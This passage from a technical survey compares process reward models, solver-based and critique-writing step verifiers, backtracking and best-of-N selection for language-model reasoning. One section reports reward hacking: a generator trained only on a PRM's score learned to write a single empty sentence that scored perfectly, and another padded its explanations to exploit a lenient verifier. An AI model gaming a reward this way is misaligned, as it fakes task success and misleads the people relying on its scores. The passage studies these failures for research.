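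They recommend checking these gaps, and comparing width two with width one on a small trial set, before running a wider search. They also suggest subtracting the estimated bias from the top score. This correction can't change which candidate wins within a pool, but it matters for a trigger that compares the best of several candidates with a fixed threshold. If one wrong step in ten passes the threshold, the best of eight wrong steps passes it 57% of the time.

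### What PRMs overlook

Rare overrated steps are a problem only if real PRMs produce them. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested for this in two 7B PRMs, one from Skywork and one from the Qwen team, by altering ProcessBench solutions. Some edits changed only the style, for example by rephrasing a step or making it wordier. Others changed the logic, for example by adding a false assumption or changing the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer matched it.

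| Change | Average change in score, Qwen PRM | Average change in score, Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| An invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| An unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question at all | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style changes largely left both PRMs' scores unaffected, as they should. The effects of corrupted logic were uneven. The Qwen PRM's score fell sharply for most invented assumptions but barely changed for many others, and Skywork's PRM lowered its scores only slightly. For unrelated questions, the paper's text describes Skywork's PRM as the better detector, but its table of averages shows a larger drop for the Qwen PRM. Tiwari and colleagues also found that text optimised against a PRM can raise its score for flawed solutions, though this worked much better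 on a small Skywork PRM than on the 7B models.

They interpret the pattern as evidence that PRMs detect fluent text instead of checking reasoning. But the Qwen PRM caught most numerical mismatches, so the results show only that some kinds of wrong step keep nearly the same score as the correct version. Those are the steps that repeated sampling will let through.

### Selecting against a score and training against it

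Sampling at inference leaves the generator unchanged. Choosing one of N samples can make a given text at most N times as likely, because the text has to appear among the samples. With 16 samples, a text that the generator writes once in a million times is chosen at most 16 times in a million. Training has no such limit and can turn a one-in-a-million response into the usual one.

Selecting at every step falls between these cases. With eight tries per step, the factor is at most eight at each position, but over 20 steps it can reach 8^20, or about 10^18. Selecting at every step can therefore move the output much further from what the generator normally produces than best-of-N can with the same number of samples per choice.

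To measure what happens without the limit, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5B Qwen generator on 2024 AIME problems, using only a PRM's score as the reward. With a 1.5B Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen team's 7B PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The generator had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so a PRM trained to find the first wrong step has nothing to penalize.

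A 1.5B model can solve very few AIME problems, so the low accuracy is less surprising than the high scores. To find the source of the Skywork score, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained generator's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained generator averaged 0.246, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had hardly changed their scores, so the generator had learned wording that the PRM favours and that ordinary solutions seldom use.

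*VeriGate* (2026) reports the same divergence in its own training runs. When the PRM's score was the only reward, it rose quickly while the share of correct final answers barely changed.

A similar failure can occur during search, without any training. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues compared ways of using extra computation at inference. On easy mathematics problems, beam search guided by a PRM became less accurate as it used more computation, although on harder ones it did better than best-of-N. Some of the solutions it chose ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others had only one or two steps. Empty steps are a more realistic danger for search than bizarre ones, because generators often write empty steps and a correctness score doesn't penalize them.

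Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, connect selection and training through the selection error, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two texts, counting ties as half. They measured it exactly in a task where a model explains why a security rule allowed or blocked an action. A program can work out which features of the request determined the decision, so it can calculate an explanation's true quality.

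One imperfect verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it could not detect irrelevant ones. Its selection error was 0.208. Training a 4B model on this verifier's score brought the reported score to 0.940 but lowered the true score from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features in one case where three were enough. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871.

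Selection error alone didn't predict the damage. A verifier with random errors had a higher selection error, 0.308, but its errors weakened the training signal without teaching the model to pad. In the original runs, as selection error rose, damage grew 2.3 times as fast for verifiers that scored too high as for those that scored too low. Arunkumar and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in replications, but the size of the damage varied. The task is very different from step-by-step mathematics, but the result agrees with the calculations above in that wrong approvals do more harm than wrong rejections when a process can search for them.

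### Making verifiers harder to fool

One response to this problem is to train the PRM on mistakes chosen to deceive it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) pairs the PRM with a second language model, the adversary, which rewrites correct steps as wrong ones. The PRM receives +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each incorrect one. The adversary receives +1 if the PRM accepts its wrong step, 0 if the PRM rejects it, and −1 if the rewritten step is still correct. A program decides whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing its numbers, terms and order of operations with the reference solution.

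The PRM and the adversary take turns training, so the adversary's mistakes get subtler as the PRM improves. In one dice problem, the adversary first miscounted the odd faces and later took a simple average of probabilities where the problem required a weighted one. Half of the PRM's training steps are correct, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the adversary, so the PRM can still detect old mistakes.

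Juneja and colleagues trained the PRM on the MATH dataset with 8B models and used it to guide four larger generators, with at most five samples per step. The strongest competing PRM came from ReST-MCTS, which collects training data by tree search. The averages below are simple means over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Generator | MATH500, ReST-MCTS | MATH500, adversarial | OlympiadBench, ReST-MCTS | OlympiadBench, adversarial | Average, ReST-MCTS | Average, adversarial |
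|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.6% | 91.4% | 84.3% | 89.4% | 80.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.0% | 91.0% | 84.7% | 90.4% | 80.3% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 93.2% | 91.4% | 84.3% | 90.7% | 79.9% | 81.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.4% | 80.0% | 40.3% | 44.0% | 51.0% | 52.9% |

The adversarial PRM did no better on MATH500, the benchmark closest to its training data, but gained four to six points on OlympiadBench. The paper claims gains of 3.4 points on average and 5.3 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions, but its table shows about 2.3 and 3.1. The PRM also consistently missed some kinds of mistakes. In one solution, the generator applied a test for alternating series to a series that doesn't alternate, and the PRM accepted the step. The adversary rarely produced such errors, so the PRM had little chance to learn to catch them.

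With at most five samples per step, the experiment gives little evidence about the larger pools in which rare overrated steps become likely. It also tested PRM scores as a training reward for Gemma-3-12B on MATH problems. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 76.8% to 86.8% with the adversarial PRM, 83.0% with the ReST-MCTS PRM and 80.0% with a reward for correct final answers. Even the ordinary ReST-MCTS PRM improved accuracy, so training on PRM scores doesn't always end in empty answers. The better outcome could be explained by the generator, which was eight times the size of the one in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, or by the much easier problems.

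Adversarial training has also helped with outcome reward models. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), 3B and 8B Llama generators drifted less from their starting behaviour when trained against adversarially trained reward models than against ordinary ones, and a language-model judge preferred the resulting replies.

*VeriGate* leaves the PRM unchanged and trains on the final-answer check, using step scores only for problems where that check gives no signal to learn from. In its experiments, the PRM's score and the share of correct answers then rose together. A backtracking method could similarly use step scores to decide where to resample and a final check to decide which solution to return, but only on tasks where such a check exists.

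## Verifiers that check steps with solvers or written reasons

A PRM returns a score without a reason. A method that rejects a step based on that score can resample, but it cannot give the generator feedback on what went wrong, and the score alone doesn't show whether the rejection was justified. Some verifiers give grounds for their verdicts. One kind translates a step into formal logic and runs a solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. Another is a language model that writes an analysis of the step before judging it.

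A solver's verdict means the same thing on every problem, so it doesn't need the calibration that PRM scores do. Solvers and verifiers that write out their reasons can also give the generator a reason for rejecting a step. Their weaknesses differ from a PRM's, because a solver checks only the formal translation of a step, and a written analysis can be plausible but wrong.

### How LogicTrack checks a step

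*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver on questions that ask whether a claim follows from given premises. The generator must write each step in three parts. The context lists the premises and earlier conclusions that the step uses, the explanation states any background knowledge, and the conclusion is the new claim. For example, the context might be "Maria is Tom's mother", the explanation "a mother is a parent" and the conclusion "Maria is Tom's parent".

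GPT-4o-mini translates the three parts into formulas. The solver, Z3, then tests the context and explanation together with the negation of the conclusion. If these can't all be true at once, the conclusion follows. The step's score, the Solver-based Backtracking Reward, is

SBR = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

Fidelity is 1 if the formulas are based on the premises and not on the claim being checked, any added background knowledge is acceptable, and the formulas don't contradict each other. Otherwise it is 0. The last condition is needed because any conclusion follows from contradictory formulas. Verification is 1 if the solver shows that the conclusion follows, 0 if the solver refutes it or the translation is still malformed after several attempts, and a constant α between 0 and 1 if the solver can't decide.

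LogicTrack accepts a step if its score is at least 0.8 and the average score of all steps so far is at least 0.5. The paper gives no values for λ and α, but for any λ between 0.2 and 0.8, a step that gets 0 on either part scores below 0.8, so the trigger works as a pair of tests. α matters only for undecided steps, which reach 0.8 at λ = 0.5 if α is at least 0.6.

After a rejection, LogicTrack keeps the verified prefix, adds a short account of the failure from the solver's log, and has the generator rewrite the step. If two tries fail, it uses the candidate with the higher score anyway. Only these forced steps can pull the average score below 0.5, since every accepted step scores at least 0.8. A low average can then cause a good step to be rejected. For example, if the first two steps were forced through with scores of 0, a flawless third step would fail because the average would be 1/3.

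### LogicTrack's results

The tests used seven generators and eight datasets, including synthetic rule puzzles (ProofWriter and ProntoQA), science questions (QASC) and questions on American tax law (SARA). The baseline was a single solution written from the same prompt. The table gives averages weighted by dataset size.

| Generator | Right answers, baseline | Right answers, LogicTrack | Right with every step verified, baseline | Right with every step verified, LogicTrack | Steps still unverified, LogicTrack |
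|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% | 81.1% | 19.4% | 27.3% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% | 78.5% | 21.5% | 46.6% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% | 70.4% | 26.1% | 39.7% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 56.8% | 9.2% | 32.8% | 18.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.6% | 52.8% | 18.4% | 29.8% | 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% | 70.6% | 16.3% | 35.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.0% | 75.1% | 23.8% | 41.4% | 26.9% |

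Answer accuracy rose by about 3 points on average, while the share of right answers with every step verified rose by about 17. The larger gain is weaker evidence of better reasoning than it seems, because the same solver check both guides the search and measures the result. Retrying steps until they pass the check will raise the share of steps that pass whether or not the reasoning improves.

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 56 pairs of generator and dataset, fell in 18 and stayed the same in 9. GPT-4o-mini gained the most, with 98 more correct answers on about 1,250 questions, and 51 of those came from ProofWriter. But its accuracy on LogiQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions, fell from 61.9% to 54.6%.

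Hu and colleagues tested the two parts of the score separately on SARA.

| Score used by the trigger | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 60.3% | 52.9% |
| Fidelity only | 71.0% | 64.0% |
| Verification only | 73.2% | 62.5% |
| Both | 73.2% | 63.6% |

Most of the accuracy gain remained without the test of whether the conclusion follows. For Llama, the fidelity test alone did better than the full score by only one question. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search using the same score did worse than simple backtracking for GPT-4o-mini and slightly better for Llama.

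LogicReward, an earlier method, uses solver checks on finished solutions to choose training data. Its released Llama model had an unweighted average of 43.4% across the eight datasets, against 57.7% for LogicTrack. But the original Llama model averaged 57.5%, so LogicReward is a weak baseline and we can learn little from the comparison.

LogicTrack does not include a comparison with best-of-N, and Hu and colleagues do not report token counts or running times. Each candidate step takes at least one call to the translator and one to a language model that judges whether the translation is faithful. A ten-step solution therefore needs at least 20 extra calls, or at least 40 if every step takes two tries.

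They also used the search records to train generators to backtrack without a solver. Many of the roughly 6,000 training examples contained a rejected step, a special backtrack marker and the corrected continuation. Llama's accuracy rose to 68.1%, compared with 56.8% when it used the solver, but fewer of its steps passed the solver's check. The examples came mostly from the training portions of the same datasets, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the question types.

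### What a solver can't check

If GPT-4o-mini misreads a premise when translating a step for the solver, Z3 can approve a wrong step or reject a right one. False background knowledge can also cause errors. If the explanation includes the assumption that every guardian is a parent, the solver will accept any conclusion that follows from it. LogicTrack prompts its fidelity judge to flag only direct and unambiguous conflicts with the premises, so a false assumption that doesn't conflict with them may pass.

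Some steps don't fit the format. Even with LogicTrack, between a fifth and a half of steps remained unverified, and with Gemini the unverified share rose on three of the eight datasets. Qwen2.5-7B answered the QASC questions without writing any steps, so there was nothing to check. An undecided verdict is also ambiguous. Hu and colleagues give it partial credit because the step may be beyond the solver, but by their definitions a non sequitur, which the premises neither prove nor refute, seems to get the same credit.

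A valid step can also be useless, such as one that only restates a premise. Such a step always passes a test of logical validity, just as an empty opening sentence can score well with a PRM trained to find mistakes. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) has the solver also check that a valid step isn't true by definition and adds something to what earlier steps established. The paper uses these checks as a training reward, but they could also trigger backtracking.

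Other systems allow for errors in the translation itself. In *Theoria* (2026), the translator must state and justify every premise in a separate step before using it, and a filter removes overly strict objections before any repair starts. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks a finished solution in two directions. One check tests the answer against the conditions of the problem, and the other goes through the solution's main claims in order and stops at the first that fails. After a failure, the system can revise either the solution or the plan for checking it, so a bad check need not change a good solution. A language model gives the verdict, using solver results as evidence. On 170 competition problems, BiVerify averaged 13.5 points above the best earlier method in the comparison.

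Restricting the format removes most of the translation problem. In *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku solves logic-grid puzzles by making one claim at a time, such as that Alice's pet is the cat. A program keeps a table of the values still possible for each person, rejects any claim that leaves someone with none, and reports the exact contradiction to the model. The check is deterministic but tests only consistency, so a guess that conflicts with nothing accepted so far passes even if no clue supports it.

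SymStep solved 28 of 35 puzzles from a public benchmark, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning solved none. That zero may be unreliable, because the researchers found that a larger Claude model's zero on other puzzles came from a program that misread its answers. SymStep applies only to problems that can be written as checkable constraints.

### Verifiers that write before they judge

A language model can check steps that no solver can handle. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, a generative PRM first writes a critique of the step and then judges it. The score comes from the model's raw preferences for the words "yes" and "no" after the critique, q_yes and q_no:

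score = e^(q_yes) / (e^(q_yes) + e^(q_no))

If the preferences are 2 and 0, the score is 0.88. The trigger can then compare the score to a threshold, as with an ordinary PRM. In *R-PRM* (2025), the critique covers the earlier steps and the current step's purpose, data source, consistency with the earlier steps, and calculations. *GenPRM* also has the verifier write and run code to test the step.

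Verifiers that write out their reasons before scoring a step seem to need less training data. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that a generative PRM trained on as few as 8,000 synthetic critiques outperformed PRMs that output only a score and were trained on datasets orders of magnitude larger. Models that reason at length also led the 2024 ProcessBench comparison, but they differ from the small PRMs in general ability, so their lead can't be attributed to written reasoning alone.

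Verifiers that write critiques have to generate extra text. For a solution with 20 steps of 60 tokens, or 1,200 tokens in all, a 200-token critique of each step adds 4,000 tokens. Drawing four critiques per step and averaging their scores adds 16,000. A single-number PRM only has to read the solution. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes single-number PRMs as attractive when efficiency at inference matters.

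A plausible critique can still be wrong. On Tyen and colleagues' bracket task, GPT-4 rejected most error-free solutions when it reasoned in writing about each step. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that feedback quality is the main bottleneck in self-correction, and that results get worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the generator. If the generator made a mistake because it lacked a fact, its own critique can't supply that fact.

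### STRIDE: restarting from the first criticised step

*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses written critiques to choose restart points, but only during training. At test time, the trained generator writes one solution without a verifier or backtracking.

Training alternates between three phases:

1. The generator practises on problems and earns a reward only for right final answers.
2. The verifier writes a critique and a verdict for each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. Its reward depends only on whether that last verdict is right.
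3. For problems on which every attempt failed and the verifier recognised the failure, the method finds the first step that the critique calls wrong. The generator then restarts from every position up to and including that step.

If the first criticised step is step 3, there are three restart points, before steps 1, 2 and 3. When it restarts at step 3, the generator sees the critique and must correct the error. When it restarts at step 1 or 2, it must continue from the accepted prefix. The earlier restart points allow for a critique that places the error at a later step than the one where it occurred, the same problem that led Thought-ICS to go back to the wrong step.

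The third phase matters because the generator learns only when attempts at the same problem earn different rewards. Training gives each attempt a weight of (reward − average reward) / standard deviation. If one of five attempts is right, it gets a weight of 2 and the others get −0.5. If all five are wrong, every weight is 0. Restarts can produce a right answer where ordinary attempts produced none. If a bad critique makes all the restarts fail, the weights are 0 again, so the critique does little harm.

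With a 7B Qwen generator, STRIDE reached 84.6% on MATH500, compared with 74.6% for training on final answers alone and 81.4% for TANGO, which also trains a verifier but converts its verdicts into numerical step rewards. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, STRIDE reached 51.1%, final-answer training 37.0% and TANGO 46.1%. The gains were smaller with Llama-3.1-8B, where STRIDE reached 36.0%, final-answer training 32.3% and TANGO 33.5%. STRIDE took about 40 hours of training and final-answer training took 32, but extending final-answer training to 40 hours raised its MATH500 score to 75.2% at best.

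The critiques improved during training but remained unreliable. GPT-5, acting as judge, scored their accuracy in locating errors at 0.08 when training began and 0.68 when it ended. With a verifier frozen before any training, STRIDE reached only 75.2%.

### Does telling the generator what failed help?

Most tests of feedback compare it with making no second attempt, so they can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of trying again. The proper control is blind resampling, in which the generator tries again without any information about the failure. STRIDE makes this comparison for individual steps.

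| Restart points in training | Critique shown | MATH500 after training | Success rate on problems where every attempt had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First criticised step | no | 74.8% | 1.2% |
| First criticised step | yes | 78.5% | 3.4% |
| Every step up to it | no | 79.1% | 3.8% |
| Every step up to it | yes | 84.6% | 6.8% |

Critiques added 3.7 points with one restart point and 5.5 with several. Using several restart points instead of one added a similar amount, 4.3 points without critiques and 6.1 with them. But each row comes from a generator trained separately to restart in that way, so the results don't show that an ordinary generator would benefit.

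An untrained generator may do worse with feedback. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026), small programming models wrote short Python functions for 378 tasks, with up to eight retries after a failed test. A blind retry used only the original prompt. The other three kinds added the failed program and either only a notice that it had failed, the test output, or the test output with a request to diagnose the problem in writing.

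| Generator | Blind retry | Failure notice | Test output | Test output and written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Blind retries worked best for the two smaller models and were statistically tied for the largest, and they used the fewest tokens in every case. Giving models the test output was never significantly better than giving them the bare notice. Verma attributes the losses to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% of blind retries. The loss was largest for the models with the weakest first attempts, and a second family of models showed the same pattern.

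These were whole programs, not steps, and every retry with feedback also showed the failed program. A step-level method can give the reason for a rejection without repeating the rejected text, which might avoid the anchoring, but Verma didn't test this.

Other results suggest that the second attempt accounts for much of the gain. Potamitis (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, found that simple retries without written feedback often outperformed more elaborate methods. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) tested feedback on problems that its models had failed in all four attempts. The models corrected some of them when told only that their answer was wrong, and also when given the right answer or a step-by-step critique.

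Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, had models revise each of eight solutions four times and then took a majority vote. On MATH500, a 1.5B Qwen model scored 29.4% with a plain vote, 55.6% with revision and 58.0% when it also wrote a critique before each revision. Across two models and five benchmarks, the critique added 0 to 6.7 points, and the 6.7-point gain came from two more correct answers out of 30. Both kinds of revision showed the model its previous solution, so neither is a control that hides it. Both also used far more computation than the plain vote.

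The content of the feedback may matter more than whether there is any. In an ablation on six puzzles, SymStep solved 72% when it reported contradictions and 100% when it instead named the cell with the fewest remaining possibilities. Claude Haiku rarely contradicted itself on these puzzles and usually failed by getting stuck in loops, which error reports don't help with. On six scheduling puzzles, however, adding the same hint to the contradiction reports cut the number solved from five to four.

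Feedback also has to improve retries enough to justify the extra tokens it uses. When the chance of success per try is small, a retry that uses 2.5 times as many tokens must succeed about 2.5 times as often to match blind resampling with the same total number of tokens. In STRIDE, the critique raised the success rate by a factor of 2.8 with one restart point and 1.8 with several, but the paper doesn't report how many tokens the critiques took. LogicTrack includes a description of the failure in every retry and has no version that leaves it out, so its gains could come from the extra tries alone.

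## Accuracy gains over choosing among finished solutions

LogicTrack, HeteroReason and several other methods in the earlier sections made their generators more accurate, but the tests compared them with a single solution or with the same method without backtracking. The generator could instead use the extra computation that backtracking takes to produce additional complete solutions, and the verifier could pick the best one. Backtracking based on step scores is worthwhile for accuracy only if it beats this alternative with the same amount of computation.

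### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison of backtracking against a best-of-N baseline gives both methods the same generator, verifier and total computation. If a larger model rewrites the rejected steps, as in methods that draft with a small model, the savings can be large, but the accuracy partly reflects the larger model. If backtracking uses a better verifier than the baseline, any difference in accuracy mostly reflects the verifier.

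The total computation has to include the verifier's. If each solution has ten steps of 60 tokens, a PRM that ranks eight finished solutions reads each one once, for 4,800 tokens. A search that samples eight candidates for every step also generates 4,800 tokens, but the PRM reads 26,400 if it rereads the whole prefix with each candidate. Storing the PRM's computation for the kept prefix reduces this to 4,800. A 72B PRM does roughly ten times as much arithmetic per token as a 7B generator, so it can account for most of the computation in either method.

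A gain over a single sample proves little, because almost any sensible way of choosing among several attempts produces one. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team showed how much the baseline matters by testing a search that sampled eight candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest PRM score and never backtracked. They used Qwen2.5-7B as the generator and averaged the results over seven benchmarks.

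| Method | Verifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single solution | none | 57.4% |
| Majority vote of eight solutions | none | 62.5% |
| Best step of eight, at every step | Skywork 7B PRM | 62.2% |
| Best step of eight, at every step | Qwen 7B PRM | 63.5% |
| Best-of-8 | Qwen 72B outcome reward model | 66.5% |
| Best step of eight, at every step | Qwen 72B PRM | 66.6% |

With the 72B PRM, the search gained 9.2 points over a single solution but only 0.1 points over best-of-8, which generated about the same number of tokens. With the smaller PRMs, it did about as well as a majority vote, which needs no verifier. The comparison with best-of-8 isn't perfectly fair, because the search used a PRM and best-of-8 used an outcome reward model. But the two 72B verifiers were about equally good at ranking finished solutions from a related generator, averaging 69.3% and 68.9%.

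Zhang and colleagues suggest that a search with backtracking might do better, since the highest-scoring step isn't always right, but they didn't test one. Dalal and colleagues found gains of 3 to 9 points for wider beam searches, but these are also gains over a single sample.

### Why the last score is the closest match to outcome-only reranking

Best-of-N selection by the last step score is the nearest PRM equivalent to outcome-only reranking. When the PRM scores the last step, its input is the whole solution, usually including the final answer, so it scores the same text as an outcome reward model would. The earlier step scores do not affect the choice.

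Ranking solutions by their lowest step score can amount to much the same thing as ranking them by their final step score. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the PRMs they tested, including Math-Shepherd's and Skywork's 7B model, gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A step chosen at random from a ten-step solution would be the final one 10% of the time. The two PRMs that the Qwen team released gave the final step the lowest score much less often.

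Choosing among finished solutions also makes little use of the ability to locate errors. The Qwen team's 72B outcome reward model scored 38.9 on ProcessBench when it judged solutions prefix by prefix, while their 72B PRM scored 78.3, but the two were almost tied at picking the best of eight solutions. Methods that intervene partway through a solution depend on the harder skill of locating errors, and they must do it well enough to beat a baseline that doesn't require it.

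### Search against best-of-8 on 23 problem sets

Cinquin and colleagues ran the most direct test of search against this baseline, using the same Qwen generator, 7B PRM and 23 problem sets as in their correlation measurements. The accuracy figures below weight every set equally. The last column gives the tokens each method generated as a multiple of best-of-8's total, about 82 million.

| Method | Accuracy | Generated tokens |
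|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 by last score | 72.7% | 1.0× |
| Majority vote of the same eight solutions | 71.4% | 1.0× |
| Best of 6 candidates at every step | 71.6% | 0.7× |
| Best of 20 candidates at every step | 71.2% | 2.3× |
| Adaptive resampling, fixed cost per try | 70.5% | 1.1× |
| Adaptive resampling, rising cost per try | 71.4% | 1.7× |
| Beam search by latest score | 71.8% | 2.5× |
| Beam search by cumulative score | 71.9% | 2.6× |
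| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 10.9× |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0× |
| Greedy best-first search, adjusted for depth | 48.1% | 8.3× |
| At least one of the eight solutions is right | 79.8% | 1.0× |

No form of search beat best-of-8 on average. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not significantly different from it, while the other search methods and the majority vote were significantly worse. The test compares the methods set by set, so the large differences in difficulty between sets don't hide differences between methods.

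The result looks worse for search once token use is counted. Beam search generated as many tokens as about 20 complete solutions, and Monte Carlo tree search as many as about 87. Cinquin and colleagues didn't run best-of-20 and best-of-87, which would have been the fair baselines. Their token counts also exclude the PRM's computation. The one search that used fewer tokens than the baseline, with six candidates per step, saved about a third of the tokens but lost 1.1 points. A fair baseline for it would be best-of-5 or so, which might lose about as much.

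For another 7.1% of the problems (last row), the generator wrote a right answer but the PRM ranked a wrong one above it. A better verifier could recover some of these without any search.

Adaptive resampling is the method closest to the loop that redraws a rejected step. It applies the Pandora's box rule to individual steps, estimating the distribution of PRM scores from the steps sampled so far. One version fixes the penalty per try at 0.05, and the other raises it as the budget runs down, so the search explores more at the start. Raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 tripled the tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. This fits the earlier finding that larger pools also contain more steps that a verifier wrongly favours.

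Greedy best-first search failed for a different reason. Only 53% of its searches reached a final answer, compared with 98% for best-of-8, so unfinished searches account for most of its failures. If scores tend to fall as a solution gets longer, the search keeps going back to short prefixes until its budget runs out. To counter this, Cinquin and colleagues tested a version meant to favour deeper prefixes, but the formula in the paper multiplies each score by the maximum depth minus the current depth, which would favour shallow ones. The version helped little, whichever prefixes the program favoured. A method that can backtrack any distance needs a limit on how often it backtracks.

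Monte Carlo tree search lost almost all of its ground on MMLU STEM, where it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. The paper doesn't explain this result, and a technical fault is possible. Without that set, tree search would average 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%, a gain of only 0.4 points for 11 times the tokens. Tree search uses only the PRM scores of finished solutions, so the search method that performed best set by set was the one that ignored the scores of unfinished prefixes.

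The AIME results are weak evidence that search helps on very hard problems. The table shows the number of correct answers on the 2024 and 2025 sets, which have 30 problems each.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 by last score | 5 | 4 |
| Best-of-8 by product of scores | 6 | 6 |
| At least one of eight right | 7 | 6 |
| Beam search by latest score | 5 | 6 |
| Beam search by cumulative score | 9 | 5 |
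| Monte Carlo tree search | 8 | 7 |

Tree search and one version of beam search solved more of the 2024 problems than eight independent samples did, even with a perfect choice among the samples. The differences were only a few problems, and independent sampling might also have found the extra answers if given 11 times the tokens.

Cinquin and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one generator with one PRM, though they expect similar results for PRMs with the same weaknesses. The null result is harder to dismiss as a mismatch between the two, because the Qwen team trained this PRM on solutions by models from the generator's family.

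### Where other studies find gains

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) report much more favourable results in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* They compared best-of-N, beam search and diverse verifier tree search, which splits the budget among several independent beam searches so that the solutions vary more. They used generators of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, seven PRMs and budgets of mostly 4 to 256 candidates. The table shows some of the accuracies on MATH-500.

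| Generator | Single solution | Majority vote | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

The claim in the paper's title is based on the 1B model's results. With 512 candidates, that model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 71.4% for a single answer from the 405B Llama model. But the 1B model solved only 10.0% of the 2024 AIME problems, while the 405B model solved 23.3%.

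These gains are over a single solution or a majority vote. The last column reports whichever method and settings did best, including best-of-N. Liu and colleagues found that best-of-N did best for the 72B generator at every level of difficulty, so that row probably contains no gain from step-level search. They also define the best strategy using the known right answers, which a working system wouldn't have, so the figures are better read as an upper estimate. Qwen2.5-7B reached 91.0% with a verifier ten times its size, and 88.0% with a 7B PRM.

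Their direct comparisons of search with best-of-N are more useful, though the paper presents them as charts. The result depended on three things.

- **The PRM.** With the Skywork and Qwen PRMs, search usually beat best-of-N on MATH-500. With Math-Shepherd's PRM and two from the RLHFlow project, best-of-N usually won, and search with a Llama-3.1-8B generator did worse than a majority vote.
- **The generator's size.** Search was better for small Qwen models and best-of-N for large ones.
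- **The problem's difficulty.** For generators under 7B, best-of-N was better on problems that the generator solved at least half of the time, and beam search was better on harder ones.

Snell and colleagues likewise found that the best method varies with difficulty. They report that choosing the method and its settings for each problem made extra computation more than four times as efficient as best-of-N. This gain comes from adapting to each problem, so it doesn't show that search beats best-of-N on problems in general. Snell and colleagues also trained their PRM on solutions from the same model it guided, whereas Liu and colleagues mostly used PRMs trained on other models' solutions.

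A short calculation shows why weak generators gain more. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each equally likely to be correct, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. Best-of-8 and a search with eight candidates per step both generate 80 steps.

| Chance that a step is right | One solution right | At least one of eight right | Perfect choice among eight at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
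| 90% | 35% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 11% | 60% | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 3% | 20% | 99.9% |

Eight complete solutions from the strongest generator almost always include a right one, so search can hardly improve the chance of finding one. Eight from the weakest include a right one only one time in five. If the PRM picks a right step 98% of the time at each position, search succeeds 82% of the time, far more often than best-of-8 could with the weakest generator. With the strongest, best-of-8 still does better if the PRM picks a right solution more than 82% of the time, and a random pick is right 74% of the time. The example overstates the benefit of search for weak generators because it assumes the same 98% for every generator, and the PRM will pick a right step less often when fewer of the candidates are right.

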